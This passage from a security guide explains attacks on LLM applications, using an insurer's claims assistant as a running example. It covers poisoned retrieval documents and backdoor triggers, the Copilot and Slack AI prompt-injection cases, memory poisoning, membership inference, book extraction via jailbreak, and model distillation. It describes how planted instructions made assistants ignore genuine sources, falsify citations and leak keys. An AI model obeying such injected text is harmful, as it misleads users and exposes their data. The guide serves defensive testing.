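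For the main experiment, Zou and colleagues picked 100 questions with short factual answers and chose a false answer to each. They planted five texts per question in a collection of 2,681,468 genuine texts from Wikipedia, from which the system retrieved five texts at a time. The attacker could not read the collection or query the answering model. With Google's PaLM 2 as the answering model, the system gave the false answer to 97% of the questions. On two larger collections, the rates were 99% and 91%. Seven other models tested on the first collection gave the false answer to between 88% and 97% of the questions.

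The comparison attacks support the two conditions, with one exception. When the researchers planted only the question, the search returned it every time, but the attack succeeded just 3% of the time. When they planted only the false passage, the attack succeeded 69% of the time, because the search returned only about half of the planted texts. On one of the larger collections, though, the false passage alone worked every time, so a plain false statement can be relevant enough to be retrieved without the question.

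The 97% looks more impressive than it is because the collection is so large. Zou and colleagues planted as many texts as the system retrieved, and on average about 96% of what the model received was planted, leaving almost no genuine evidence against the false answer. The attacker also knew the exact question, and the system had no reranker.

### Tests on more realistic systems

Later researchers have relaxed each of these assumptions. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) limits the attacker to one planted text per question and reports better results than earlier attacks. Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, tested PoisonedRAG's texts on a small open model, Llama-3-8B. The false answer appeared in 96 of 100 responses with five planted texts and in 60 of 100 with one.

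Even the lower figure overstates the harm, because text matching also counts responses that mention the false answer in order to question it. When Dahal and Xiong had another model judge the same 100 responses, it found that only 35 endorsed the false answer and was uncertain about nine more. The measured success rate with a single planted text therefore depended heavily on how the responses were scored.

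Genuine material in the store also makes poisoning harder. *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) compared attacks on fifteen datasets, ten of them expanded versions of existing ones. Success rates consistently fell as the store gained more relevant content, and two published attacks did worse than originally reported. A question that many documents answer is therefore a harder target than one with a single genuine source. The insurer is likely to hold a plumber's bank details in only one place, which makes them an easier target.

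The largest drop came from chunking and reranking. Nie, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Poison Fails After Retrieval*, ran several attacks with and without these steps. With GPT-4o answering questions from the dataset behind the 97% figure, the steps cut PoisonedRAG's success rate from 88% to 13%, and those of two newer attacks from 90% to 15% and from 94% to 32%. Chunking can separate the part of a planted document that matches the question from the part that contains the false answer. The reranker then favours chunks that make sense and answer the question on their own.

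The drop probably depends a lot on chunk size. Nie and colleagues measured how much of a planted document's similarity to the question remained in its best-matching chunk. For PoisonedRAG, the median was 32% with chunks of 128 characters, which hold about twenty words, and about 70% with chunks of 512 characters. Many applications use longer chunks than that, and a short planted text would fit entirely inside one.

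Nie and colleagues then designed an attack for systems that split documents into chunks and rerank them. Each short stretch of the planted document answers the question by itself, and the attack optimises the text against shifting chunk boundaries and a reranker of the same type as the target's. It succeeded 92% of the time, compared with 13% for PoisonedRAG. When they left the reranker out of the optimisation, the rate was 56%. Stronger answering models didn't help, as DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-Max gave the false answer slightly more often than GPT-4o.

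An attacker who copies a published poisoning method may well fail against a system with a reranker, but one who can study a similar reranker has a good chance of succeeding, at least on questions with short factual answers. These results don't establish how often poisoning would work on a particular company's system.

### False facts, hidden instructions and forged entries

All of these experiments plant false facts. A document containing a false fact looks like any other, so a filter that searches for suspicious commands won't detect it. But the attacker has to predict the question, and the false answer may have to compete with a true one.

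An attacker can carry out indirect prompt injection by hiding an instruction in content the application retrieves, and the effects can extend beyond one answer. MITRE's case studies include Morris II, a March 2024 demonstration against an email assistant that stored incoming messages and searched them when drafting replies. The researchers sent an email with a prompt that made the assistant include personal data and a copy of the prompt in its reply. When the reply reached another user with the same kind of assistant, that user's assistant stored the prompt too.

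An attacker who has learned the markers that an application puts around search results can imitate them in an email, so that part of the email looks like a separate result with a title, author and date the attacker chose. MITRE calls this False RAG Entry Injection (AML.T0071). The forged result exists only as text inside the email, so monitoring tools can miss it and nobody can delete it separately.

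Attackers can also restrict when a planted text appears. *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (2026), a survey of attacks on RAG, describes backdoor documents that a search returns only if the question contains a particular trigger. A tester who asks only ordinary questions would not see them.

### Bank details in Microsoft 365 Copilot

In August 2024, Zenity combined a false fact, hidden instructions and a forged entry in a single email. The email targeted Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions from their company's email and documents. ATLAS records the exercise as AML.CS0026.

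The researchers first worked out what Copilot searched, a step that ATLAS calls Gather RAG-Indexed Targets (AML.T0064). They found that it indexed every email in a user's inbox, including unopened ones. Anyone who could email the user could therefore add to what Copilot searched. The researchers also questioned Copilot and learned the markers that it placed around search results and the name of its internal search function.

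The researchers next used Retrieval Content Crafting (AML.T0066), writing a passage that restated a likely question about a supplier's bank details and answered it with an account number of their own. They added instructions for Copilot and refined them by trial and error on a separate copy of the assistant. They then disguised the malicious part of the email and sent it. MITRE lists the indexed email under RAG Poisoning (AML.T0070) and treats it as a form of persistence, because it can affect the answer each time a search returns it.

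The attack took effect when the user asked Copilot for the supplier's bank details before making a transfer. The search returned the email, and the imitation markers made the false passage look like an extract from a real document. The instructions told Copilot to use only this email and ignore its other sources, so the genuine bank details could also have been in the context without affecting the answer. A false fact alone would not have ensured this. Another instruction controlled the citation, so the user saw the attacker's account number with a reference to a reputable-looking file.

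The transfer was hypothetical. According to MITRE, the financial loss would follow if the user relied on the answer. Microsoft responded that it was investigating and continuing to improve its protections.

Zenity Labs' *Techniques from Zenity's GenAI Attacks Matrix Incorporated into MITRE ATLAS* describes how Zenity and MITRE used details of this exercise to develop new ATLAS techniques, including all four retrieval techniques named here. The exercise therefore isn't independent support for how ATLAS divides up these attacks. A team that follows the four entries in order will to some extent be repeating what Zenity did to Copilot.

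### A private key in Slack AI

Zenity's attacker wanted to put false information into an answer. PromptArmor's *Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via Indirect Prompt Injection* describes an attack from the same month that extracted private information. Slack AI answers questions from messages in Slack, a workplace chat service. PromptArmor, which sells monitoring of other suppliers' AI products, tested the attack in its own workspace. The exercise is AML.CS0035 in ATLAS.

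In the test, the victim was a developer who had saved an API key, a kind of password for software, in a private channel with no other members. The attacker had an ordinary account in the same workspace and could not open that channel. He created a public channel, also with no other members, and posted one message there. Slack AI searched all public channels for every user, including those the user had never joined.

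The attacker began the message with words that someone looking for the key would probably use, so that the search would return the message. In the rest, the attacker instructed Slack AI to show an error message with a link for logging in again, and to put the key into the link's address. The attacker didn't need to know the key, because the model would find it in the victim's own private message.

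When the developer asked Slack AI for the key, the search returned both the private message and the attacker's message. Slack AI followed the attacker's instruction and showed the link. Clicking it would send the key to the attacker's server. The answer cited only the developer's private channel, and the attacker's message didn't appear on the first page of search results, so the developer had little chance of tracing the cause.

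Slack's search followed everyone's read permissions. The developer was allowed to read both messages. The attacker never gained access to the private channel and only needed permission to post somewhere the developer's searches covered.

Slack found the report's evidence insufficient. It replied that all members of a workspace can search for and view messages in public channels, and that this was intended. The reply correctly described who could read the attacker's message, but it didn't address the fact that the message controlled an answer containing private data.

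The attack required an account in the workspace and a click from the victim, and the planted message named the service the key belonged to. PromptArmor believed a vaguer message could collect other secrets too, because the search had returned other messages about keys. In a second test, a planted message made Slack AI show a phishing link, and this time the citation did point to the attacker's channel.

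On 14 August 2024, the day PromptArmor reported the problem, Slack AI also began to search uploaded files. PromptArmor expected that an outsider without an account could then attack by getting an employee to upload a PDF with hidden instructions. It had finished its tests before the change and didn't try this attack.

### Poisoned memory

Some assistants also keep a memory of facts and preferences that carries over between conversations. The assistant writes to this memory itself, so an attacker can try to get it to save something false or harmful. ATLAS covers this under AI Agent Context Poisoning (AML.T0080, Demonstrated). The Memory sub-technique (AML.T0080.000) affects later conversations, while Thread (AML.T0080.001) affects the rest of one conversation. If several people share a thread with an agent, such as a Slack channel, one person's message can change how the agent treats the others.

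In 2026 Microsoft reported that companies were trying to bias the public's AI assistants in their own favor. Many websites have a "Summarize with AI" button that opens the visitor's own assistant with a request already filled in. In these cases the request also told the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it in the future. Microsoft's researchers found over 50 distinct prompts of this kind, from 31 companies in 14 industries, in links collected from 60 days of email traffic. The companies were real businesses, including finance and health sites and one security vendor. Free tools for making such buttons advertised them as a way to get more citations from AI.

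Training a model to rank instructions by source offers little protection here because the request arrives as the user's own message. The user clicked the button but probably expected only a summary.

Microsoft counted attempts but did not measure how many memories changed. It found that the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that some behaviours it had seen earlier no longer worked. Still, the attempts targeted real users, which is more than MITRE's Demonstrated label for the Memory sub-technique implies. Whether they should count as Realized depends on whether a company that plants advertising is an attacker, and on whether any of the attempts worked.

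Controlled tests suggest that saving a false memory is often easier than making it affect later responses. *Hidden in Memory* (2026) tested 25 attacks by hand on the public versions of ChatGPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and each assistant saved the planted memory in 24 cases. The attacks were chosen because they had already worked in the paper's earlier tests, so the result confirms that the problem exists in commercial products but doesn't give a typical success rate.

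The later effect depended on whether the user returned to the subject of the planted memory. In a test with a separate program that chose which memories to load, the complete attack changed the model's answers in 41% to 74% of cases when the new request was closely related. Attacks on an agent's actions succeeded in 3% to 66% of such cases. With unrelated requests, neither kind succeeded more than 5% of the time. Like a planted document, a planted memory works only if the application retrieves it and the model acts on it.

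Higher figures from earlier research call for some caution. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) notes that one well-known attack reportedly had over 95% success at planting memories and over 70% at changing behaviour on most datasets, but largely under idealised conditions. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) criticises many attacks for assuming that the attacker has access to the memory store or the user's account. Another attack required the agent to save the same text hundreds of times, which a simple check for duplicates would prevent.

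The design of the memory system also affects how easily an attacker can poison it. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) identified four channels through which text can enter an agent's memory, and found that agents that save and retrieve more readily are easier to exploit. In *MemoryDojo* (2026), a benchmark of memory-poisoning attacks, every memory system tested was affected, but to very different degrees. Mem0, which uses a language model to extract facts from a conversation, saved the planted content in about 61% of cases. The extraction step may have removed some of the harmful detail.

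### Defences that act on retrieval

The most dependable defence is to control which sources can answer a question, because this doesn't require anyone to recognise the attack. The insurer could take suppliers' bank details only from a register that its finance department maintains. A planted email or wiki page then couldn't affect the answer, even if it matched the question perfectly.

The Slack AI case shows that this control has to cover who can write content as well as who can read it. Slack could have prevented the leak by keeping messages from channels the developer had never joined out of any context that contained private messages, though answers would have been less complete. The claims assistant has a similar problem because much of the information it needs comes from customers and repairers. The insurer can't exclude their documents altogether, but it can exclude them where a wrong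 answer would be expensive.

Provenance is a record of where each passage came from, who wrote it and when. In both exercises the citation misled the user, and in Zenity's attack this was because the attacker told the model how to cite. Ordinary program code, rather than the model, could list every passage that entered the context, with the author's name taken from the store's records. Zenity's forged document would then have appeared as an email from an outside address. The user would still have to read the list, and provenance is little help if the attacker has taken over a trusted colleague's account.

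Filters check for harmful text when a document enters the store or when a search returns it. An ingestion filter can remove invisible text and block some instructions, but false facts are much harder to recognise. Zou and colleagues tried checking for text to which a language model assigns low probability, and rewording the user's question so that it no longer matched the planted text, but neither was enough to stop PoisonedRAG.

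Some attacks leave traces that defences can use. The defences in *RAGPart & RAGMask* (2025) target texts that an attacker has optimised to rank highly. In a test with one embedding model, they cut the success rate of such an attack from 90% to 2% or less. A fluent passage that simply answers the question may leave far fewer traces.

Whether a filter works can also depend on the number of planted texts. Dahal and Xiong tested a detector that examines the similarity scores of the retrieved passages. With one planted text among five, it caught 59 of the 60 responses that contained the false answer, but with five planted texts it caught none. The detector needs genuine passages for comparison, and hardly any remained among those retrieved.

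TrustRAG, a defence that filters suspicious passages and tries to resolve conflicts between the rest, did better. With one planted text, it reduced the number of responses that endorsed the false answer from 35 to 11 out of 100. A text match would not have detected this improvement, because the false answer appeared in 60 responses both with and without TrustRAG. When Dahal and Xiong instead told the model to be careful with unreliable evidence, endorsements rose from 35 to 61.

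TrustRAG was less effective against the attack that Nie and colleagues designed for systems with chunking and reranking. With GPT-4o on their main dataset, four defences including TrustRAG lowered the attack's success rate from 92% to between 69% and 84%. These defences may still be worth having, but an attacker who has prepared for the system is still more likely to succeed than fail.

A filter that stops one kind of planted text may also fail to stop another. *RAGuard* (2026) presents a layered defence against false facts but explicitly excludes hidden instructions, backdoor triggers and floods of irrelevant documents that crowd out useful ones. Dash and colleagues found that existing defences against prompt injection do not adequately cover memory poisoning. The insurer would have to test its defences separately against each kind of content and each route into the store.

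Provenance is also useful after an attack, when someone has to remove the planted text. Deleting the original document may not be enough if the assistant has saved parts of it elsewhere. In *MemoryDojo*, planted content sometimes spread into other memories, and several copies could make a malicious instruction look like an established requirement. If the application records which document each memory came from, the insurer can find and delete the copies along with the original.

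## What can an attacker learn about the model and its training data by querying it?

Some attackers only send queries. Suppose the insurer fine-tunes its model (trains it further) on 50,000 past claims so that drafts sound more like its own handlers. Details from those claims may end up in the model's weights, where the access rights on the original files don't protect them. Anyone who can query the model may then be able to recover some of those details.

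An attacker who queries a model can test whether a given record was in its training data (membership inference), copy the model (model extraction), or reconstruct training data from the model's confidence scores (model inversion). MITRE ATLAS lists these as sub-techniques of Exfiltration via AI Inference API (AML.T0024), an inference API being the interface through which software queries a deployed model. Researchers have also made models repeat passages of their training text word for word. AML.T0024 has no sub-technique for that attack, and the closest match in ATLAS is LLM Data Leakage (AML.T0057).

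What an attacker can learn depends partly on what the API returns. Some APIs return only text, while others also return the probability the model assigned to each token.

| Attack | What the attacker starts with | What the API has to return |
|---|---|---|
| Membership inference | A complete candidate record and, for the strongest attacks, other models for comparison | Usually token probabilities |
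| Model inversion | A category of interest | Confidence scores |
| Extraction of training text | Nothing, or the opening words of a document | Text only |
| Model extraction by imitation | A large and varied set of prompts | Text only |
| Model extraction by recovering parameters | A rough idea of how the model is built | Token scores, or enough to work them out |

### How a membership test works

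Membership in the training data can be sensitive in itself. If the insurer trained a model only on claims it had investigated for fraud, an attacker could learn that a neighbour's claim was investigated by showing that the neighbour's letter was in the training data, but the attacker would need to have the letter already.

The simplest test uses the model's loss on a record. For text, this is the average of −log p over all tokens, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Training lowers the loss on the training data, so a low loss suggests the model has trained on the record. But a standard acknowledgement letter has a low loss for almost any model, and an unusual letter can have a high loss even if the model has trained on it.

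Attackers can correct for this with shadow models, which they train to imitate the target. *Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models* (2025) credits the idea to Shokri and colleagues. The attacker trains some shadow models with the record in question and others without it, then checks which group the target resembles.

Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, turned this comparison into a likelihood-ratio test called LiRA. The attacker trains many shadow models, half of them with the record, and notes each one's confidence p in the right answer. He rescales it as φ = log(p / (1 − p)), because the rescaled values roughly follow a normal (bell-shaped) curve. He then works out the mean μ and variance σ² for each group, queries the target and calculates

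Λ = N(φ_target | μ_in, σ²_in) / N(φ_target | μ_out, σ²_out)

N is the height of the normal curve at the target's value, "in" marks the models that trained on the record, and "out" marks those that did not. If Λ is above a chosen threshold, the attacker flags the record as a member. If both curves were exactly right, no other test using this value could find more members at the same false-alarm rate. For text, the attacker can use the loss in place of φ.

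Suppose the target sorts letters by type of claim and its rescaled confidence for a letter is 3, which corresponds to about 95%. If the letter is unusual, shadow models trained on it might average 3 and those trained without it 1, with a variance of 1 in both groups. Λ is then about 7.4. If the letter is routine, the averages might be 3.2 and 3.0 with the same variance, which gives a Λ of 0.98. The same confidence is therefore fairly good evidence that the unusual letter was in the training data, but no evidence that the routine one was.

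### Why false alarms matter more than accuracy

Suppose an attacker has letters from 1,000 people, 10 of which were in the training data. His test detects 10% of members and wrongly flags 1% of non-members. On average, it flags 1 of the 10 members and about 10 of the 990 non-members, so a flagged letter has about a one in eleven chance of having been in the training data.

The test would still classify about 98% of the letters correctly, but a test that never flagged anything would classify about 99% correctly, and the attacker would learn nothing from it. If the attacker could cut the false-positive rate to 0.1% while still detecting 10% of members, about half of the flagged letters would be members.

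Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend reporting how many members an attack finds at a very low false-positive rate, such as 0.1%. They tried the simple loss test on an image classifier, with equal numbers of members and non-members. The test was right about 60% of the time, but among the 1% of images with the lowest loss, where it should have been most reliable, only 48% were members. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, it found essentially no members, while LiRA found 8.4%. On a small language model, LiRA found only 1.4%.

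False positives are a problem for auditors as well as attackers. *Membership Inference via Pairwise Likelihood Ratios* (2026) argues that an attack that performs well on average may still be unsuitable for a privacy audit if most of its positive findings are wrong.

### The dispute over large language models

In 2024, membership inference seemed to barely work on large language models. In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) ran five attacks on the Pythia models, which have up to 12 billion parameters and were trained on a public dataset called the Pile. They measured success by AUC, the chance that an attack scores a random text from the training set higher than a random text from outside it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. No attack got above 0.6 on any type of text except code from GitHub.

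Duan and colleagues offered two explanations. The models had gone through a huge dataset only about once, so a single document left little trace. Members and non-members also shared text, which blurred the boundary between them. On average, 32.5% of the seven-word sequences in Wikipedia articles outside the training set appeared somewhere inside it. When the researchers changed a few words in a member, the attacks confidently classified it as a non-member. A membership test can therefore miss a letter whose contents the model has learned from a slightly different copy.

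Some earlier successes came from badly matched test data. One benchmark used Wikipedia articles from before 2017 as members and articles from after the start of 2023 as non-members, so an attack could do well by recognising old articles. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how Das and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the words in such articles, without access to the language model. The classifier identified 94.7% of members at a false-positive rate of 5%, far better than the best attack proposed for that benchmark.

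Wang and colleagues avoided this by using a copy of each model saved partway through training. Documents the model had already seen were the members, and documents from later in the same shuffled sequence were the non-members. On Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, none of six published attacks had an AUC significantly above 0.5.

The attacks in these negative results did not use large sets of shadow models, because training even one language model is expensive. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) did use them in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*. They trained over 4,000 models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters and ran LiRA with 128 shadow models for each target in most experiments. The attack clearly beat guessing, but its AUC stayed below 0.7 when the target had been trained, as is usual, with a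 single pass over an amount of data suited to its size.

Repeated training on the same data made the attack stronger. For a model with 44 million parameters, training twice on half the data instead of once on all of it raised the AUC from 0.620 to 0.744. Model size had a less regular effect. When the researchers increased the training data along with the model size, the AUC was 0.699 at 85 million parameters and 0.553 at about 1 billion.

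In one experiment, 713 of the 1,000 records that LiRA rated most likely to be in the training data were in it. Half of all the candidates were in the training data, so random guessing would have found about 500. If only 1 candidate in 100 had been in the training data, about 2% of the flagged records would have been, assuming the same ratio of detection rate to false-alarm rate.

These results suggest that a language model keeps some trace of individual documents, but that attacks that use little compute can't reliably detect it. An outsider who wants to test the original training data of a leading commercial model is in a worse position than Hayes and colleagues, because he doesn't know what the training data was and can't afford to train 128 similar models. He may do better by testing a whole collection, such as a publisher's archive, because weak signals from many documents add up.

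### Fine-tuned models leak more

Fine-tuning usually makes several passes through a much smaller dataset than pretraining, so each record has more influence. The attacker may also be able to compare the fine-tuned model with its base model, because many companies fine-tune models that anyone can download.

In *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models*, Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski (2026) built an attack that compares a fine-tuned model with the original. The attacker runs a record through both models and looks only at the tokens where the fine-tuned model's first guess is wrong. At each of these, the attacker measures how much fine-tuning raised or lowered the log-probability of the right token. The score is the total of the increases divided by the total of the decreases. A high score suggests that the record was in the fine-tuning data,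 because training on a text raises the probability of its tokens even where the model still guesses wrong.

On GPT-2, a small older model, fine-tuned on Wikipedia text, this attack found 66.3% of members at a false-positive rate of 1%, compared with 17.5% for the best earlier attack. If it found the same share of members among the insurer's 1,000 letters, it would flag about 17 letters, of which about 7 would be members. That list would be much more useful than one with 1 member among 11 letters.

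The attack's success depended heavily on the fine-tuning method. Full fine-tuning can change every weight in the model, while LoRA, which needs less computation, leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. The table shows the share of members that the attack found at a false-positive rate of 1% on news articles from the XSum dataset.

| Model | Full fine-tuning | LoRA |
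|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 82.6% | 1.5% |
| GPT-2-XL | 98.6% | 7.7% |
| Llama-2, 7 billion parameters | 99.0% | 17.6% |

LoRA does not make a model safe, though. On another set of news articles, the attack found 46.7% of members in a Llama-2 model fine-tuned with LoRA.

Other work also suggests that a comparison model helps. *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models* (2026) reports an average AUC of 0.826 for its attack across six datasets, while attacks without a comparison model reached only about 0.6. On one of these datasets, its attack identified 19.8% of members at a false-positive rate of 1%. Rates vary so much between datasets and training methods that the insurer would have to measure its own model.

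### Model inversion

In an inversion attack, the attacker starts from a category rather than a record. Suppose the insurer offers a classifier that gives each claim a fraud score. An attacker could submit a made-up claim, change one detail at a time and keep the changes that raise the score. He would gradually arrive at what the model treats as a typical fraudulent claim.

MITRE describes model inversion (AML.T0024.001) as reconstructing training data from confidence scores, and warns that the result could include private information. Carlini and colleagues describe a more limited result, in which inversion recovers aggregate features of a group instead of individual training examples. A reconstructed typical fraudulent claim might not match any real customer's claim, but it could still harm someone if the category contained only that person's records. The claims assistant returns text without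 category scores, so it gives an attacker little information to use for inversion.

### Getting training text out of deployed models

An attacker can extract training text without already having the record. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020) recovered hundreds of verbatim training passages from GPT-2, each of which appeared in only one document in the training data.

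Companies later trained their models to behave as chat assistants, which made extraction look much harder. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues found a type of prompt that made the model then behind ChatGPT stop writing like an assistant and produce ordinary web text. They recovered over 10,000 training examples for about $200 in queries. They told OpenAI before publishing, and as far as they knew, the attack did not work on other companies' deployed models.

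OpenAI had not published its training data, so Nasr and colleagues compared the model's output with nine terabytes of public web text to show that it came from the training data. They counted only exact matches of at least 50 tokens. To test how long a coincidental match could be, they searched the same text for passages from news articles newer than the public datasets. Apart from direct quotations, these articles never shared more than 25 consecutive tokens with the older text, so the researchers set the threshold at twice that length to be safe.

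Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tried to recover much longer texts from four commercial models in August and September 2025. They gave each model a short opening from a book and asked for the rest. If the first reply was close enough to the original, they kept asking the model to continue, without providing any more of the book's text. They saw only the text that the model returned. Two models refused at first, so the researchers used a jailbreak that automatically tried many variations of the request. The jailbreak took 258 attempts with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 5,179 with GPT-4.1.

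The table gives their results for the first Harry Potter book. The share includes only nearly exact passages of at least 100 words, in the right order. The cost covers the requests to continue.

| Model | Jailbreak | Share of the book recovered | Longest passage | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Yes | 95.8% | 6,658 words | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | No | 76.8% | 9,070 words | $2.44 |
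| Grok 3 | No | 70.3% | 6,337 words | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | Yes | 4.0% | 821 words | $1.37 |

These figures come from the best runs, and the settings differed for each model, so they can't be used to rank the models by risk. Ahmed and colleagues also chose mostly books that another model was known to have memorised heavily. Even so, most of their experiments recovered no more than 10% of a book. GPT-4.1's figure is low partly because the model refused to continue at the end of the first chapter, so it may have memorised more than it produced.

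As a control, the researchers tried a novel published on 31 July 2025, after the training data for all four models ended. None of the models got past the first step with it, so it is unlikely that they were simply good at guessing how a novel continues.

The percentages may not apply to the newer models released since. A famous book is also a much easier target than a customer's letter, because copies and quotations of it are all over the web. But the experiment shows that refusals and output filters do not reliably protect text that a model has memorised.

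A membership test can't replace an extraction test, because an attacker can learn that a model trained on a record even when the model is unlikely to output it. Hayes and colleagues checked whether they could extract any of the 713 members that LiRA had correctly identified. For the easiest one to extract, an attacker would need about 230,000 attempts to have a 90% chance of success.

### Copying the model

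"Model extraction" can mean recovering some of a model's parameters or training another model to imitate its answers. Carlini and colleagues recovered parameters in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024). At its last step, a language model multiplies a list of d numbers by a large matrix to get a score for every token in its vocabulary. The vocabulary may have tens of thousands of tokens, but d is often only a few thousand, so every set of scores is a combination of the same d lists. An attacker who collects more than d sets of scores can use linear algebra to find d and then the matrix, up to a change of coordinates.

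The researchers recovered this matrix from two of OpenAI's older models for less than $20. The attack works only if the API reveals enough about the token scores, so a provider can block it by revealing less. The attacker gets only the last layer, which can't work as a model on its own.

MITRE's entry for model extraction (AML.T0024.002) describes only training a model to imitate the target. The attacker doesn't learn the target's parameters, but may get a model that does much of the same work with no fee per query. Developers often use the same technique, which they call distillation, to train a model on the outputs of a stronger one of their own.

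In September 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of distilling American models on an industrial scale. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns...* (2026) alleges that the six companies took billions of tokens from models including Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, starting in late 2024 at the latest. According to the agencies, the companies got around regional restrictions through resellers and proxy services, their developers shared premium subscriptions bought in bulk, and some requests were meant to collect the models' step-by-step reasoning as well as their final answers.

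The agencies describe distillation as "a legitimate and useful technique in AI research", but object to its scale, the evasion of restrictions and the breach of the American companies' terms of use. *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...* (Reuters, 2026) reported that Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique in talks that July, before the advisory came out. Both sides can accept the technique as legitimate and still disagree about whether a company may use it on a competitor's model without permission.

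The importance of distillation is harder to establish. The agencies call it the core of the six companies' development strategy. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) points out that neither the advisory nor Anthropic's separate figures measure its role in China's AI sector as a whole. Among Reuters' sources, a US official called distillation the main reason Chinese models had caught up, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

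Some details in the advisory also don't fit together. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models DeepSeek used to train R1 and V3, but R1 came out in early 2025, months before either of them. They can't have contributed to R1, though they could have contributed to later versions of V3.

The agencies advise American companies to look for new accounts that immediately reach their maximum usage, and for accounts whose usage is out of proportion to their subscription. They also recommend that companies subtly alter the answers they give suspected distillers. A legitimate customer with heavy traffic could also be suspected, and might then receive worse answers without knowing why.

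### Why only model extraction is "Realized"

MITRE last changed its model extraction entry in May 2026, so the entry was already labeled Realized when the September accusation appeared. The entries for membership inference and inversion don't explain why these are labeled only Feasible, but the attacks themselves suggest some reasons.

Model extraction has an obvious commercial reward and needs only the model's text output. It also takes many queries, so the provider has a chance to notice it and report an incident. Membership inference is usually less rewarding, because the attacker must already have the record and gets only an uncertain answer about whether it was in the training data. The best attacks also need token probabilities and at least one comparison model. Nearly all the published results come from models that researchers trained themselves or downloaded, which fits MITRE's definition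 of Feasible.

The lower label may also reflect how hard these attacks are to detect. Once an attacker has prepared comparison models, he can test whether a record was in the training data with a single query that looks like any other. So a lack of known incidents is weaker evidence of safety for membership inference than for an attack that needs millions of queries.

### Which tests to run

A team that rents a model and adds only a system prompt and a document store can skip most of these tests, and its time is usually better spent probing the application's own instructions and stored documents. The team doesn't know what was in the provider's training data, so it can't check the results of a membership test, and it couldn't retrain the model if it found a leak. Copying the model is mainly the provider's problem. The insurer should still check whether its contract lets the provider train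 on claims that pass through the assistant. It could also briefly test whether the assistant recites long published texts, since the replies go out in the insurer's name.

If the insurer fine-tunes a model, membership inference and text extraction become worth testing. The insurer has an advantage over an attacker because it knows which claims it used. Before training, it should remove duplicates from the whole collection and set aside a random sample of claims as non-members. Using newer claims as non-members would repeat the mistake with the Wikipedia dates. The sample also has to be large. With 1,000 non-members, a false-positive rate of 0.1% means a single false alarm, so one misclassified claim could change the result. Ilić and colleagues used 10,000 members and 10,000 non-members.

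A common test for extraction is to give the model the first 50 tokens of a training record and check whether it produces the next 50 exactly. Chat models often don't continue a text in this way even if they have memorised it, so a negative result is only weak evidence that the record wasn't memorised. The insurer should run its tests with the most detailed access it can get, including token probabilities, to see how much the model has retained, and again with only what an outsider would see, to find how much of that an outsider could easily extract. If the insurer fine-tunes through a provider that hides token probabilities, it may be limited to the second set of tests.

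Model extraction tests suit a company that has spent heavily on its own model and sells access to it. Its red team could train a small model on a fixed number of the original's answers, measure how well the copy performs and check whether the company's monitoring detects the queries.

If the fine-tuned model leaks, the insurer can remove names and other personal details from the claims, train on them for fewer passes or try LoRA, and then test again. It can also use differential privacy, which trains the model with a mathematical limit on how much any one record can affect it. In their 2021 paper on LiRA, Carlini and colleagues call this the most widely deployed technique for making neural networks private. Or the insurer can keep past claims out of the training data and retrieve them when a handler needs them, so the application can check her access rights each time.

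## What can an attacker learn about the application's hidden settings and other people's data?

Keeping past claims out of the training data doesn't help much if the application leaks them another way. An attacker who can use the claims assistant, or only watch its network traffic, can try to learn how the developers set it up, what its document store contains and what other people have asked it.

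### What the attacker gains from each detail

Much of this probing is reconnaissance, which makes a later attack easier or more likely to work. The table applies the relevant MITRE entries to the claims assistant.

| What the attacker learns | ATLAS entry and maturity | What it makes easier |
|---|---|---|
| The model family | AML.T0014, Feasible | Practising prompts on the same model before sending one to the insurer |
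| The markers around retrieved text | AML.T0069.000, Demonstrated | Making part of an email look like a separate search result |
| Keywords, such as the name of the payment tool | AML.T0069.001, Demonstrated | Writing an injected instruction that calls the right tool |
| The system prompt | AML.T0056, Feasible; AML.T0069.002, Demonstrated | Wording a request to fit an exception in the rules |
| Outputs that users don't need, such as scores | AML.T0063, Demonstrated | Running membership tests, or seeing which changes to an input bring an attack closer to working |
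| The sources that the application searches | AML.T0064, Demonstrated | Choosing where to plant a document |

Asking a model who made it is a poor way to identify it. In *Just Ask*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) questioned 41 commercial models, and 11 named the wrong developer, most often OpenAI. The researchers think these models picked up the claim from other models' outputs during training.

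An attacker can identify the model behind an application more accurately by comparing its replies with those of known models. *LLMmap* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) uses queries that different models answer in characteristic ways. With as few as eight queries, it distinguished 42 model versions with over 95% accuracy. The method also worked on applications with unknown system prompts or retrieval.

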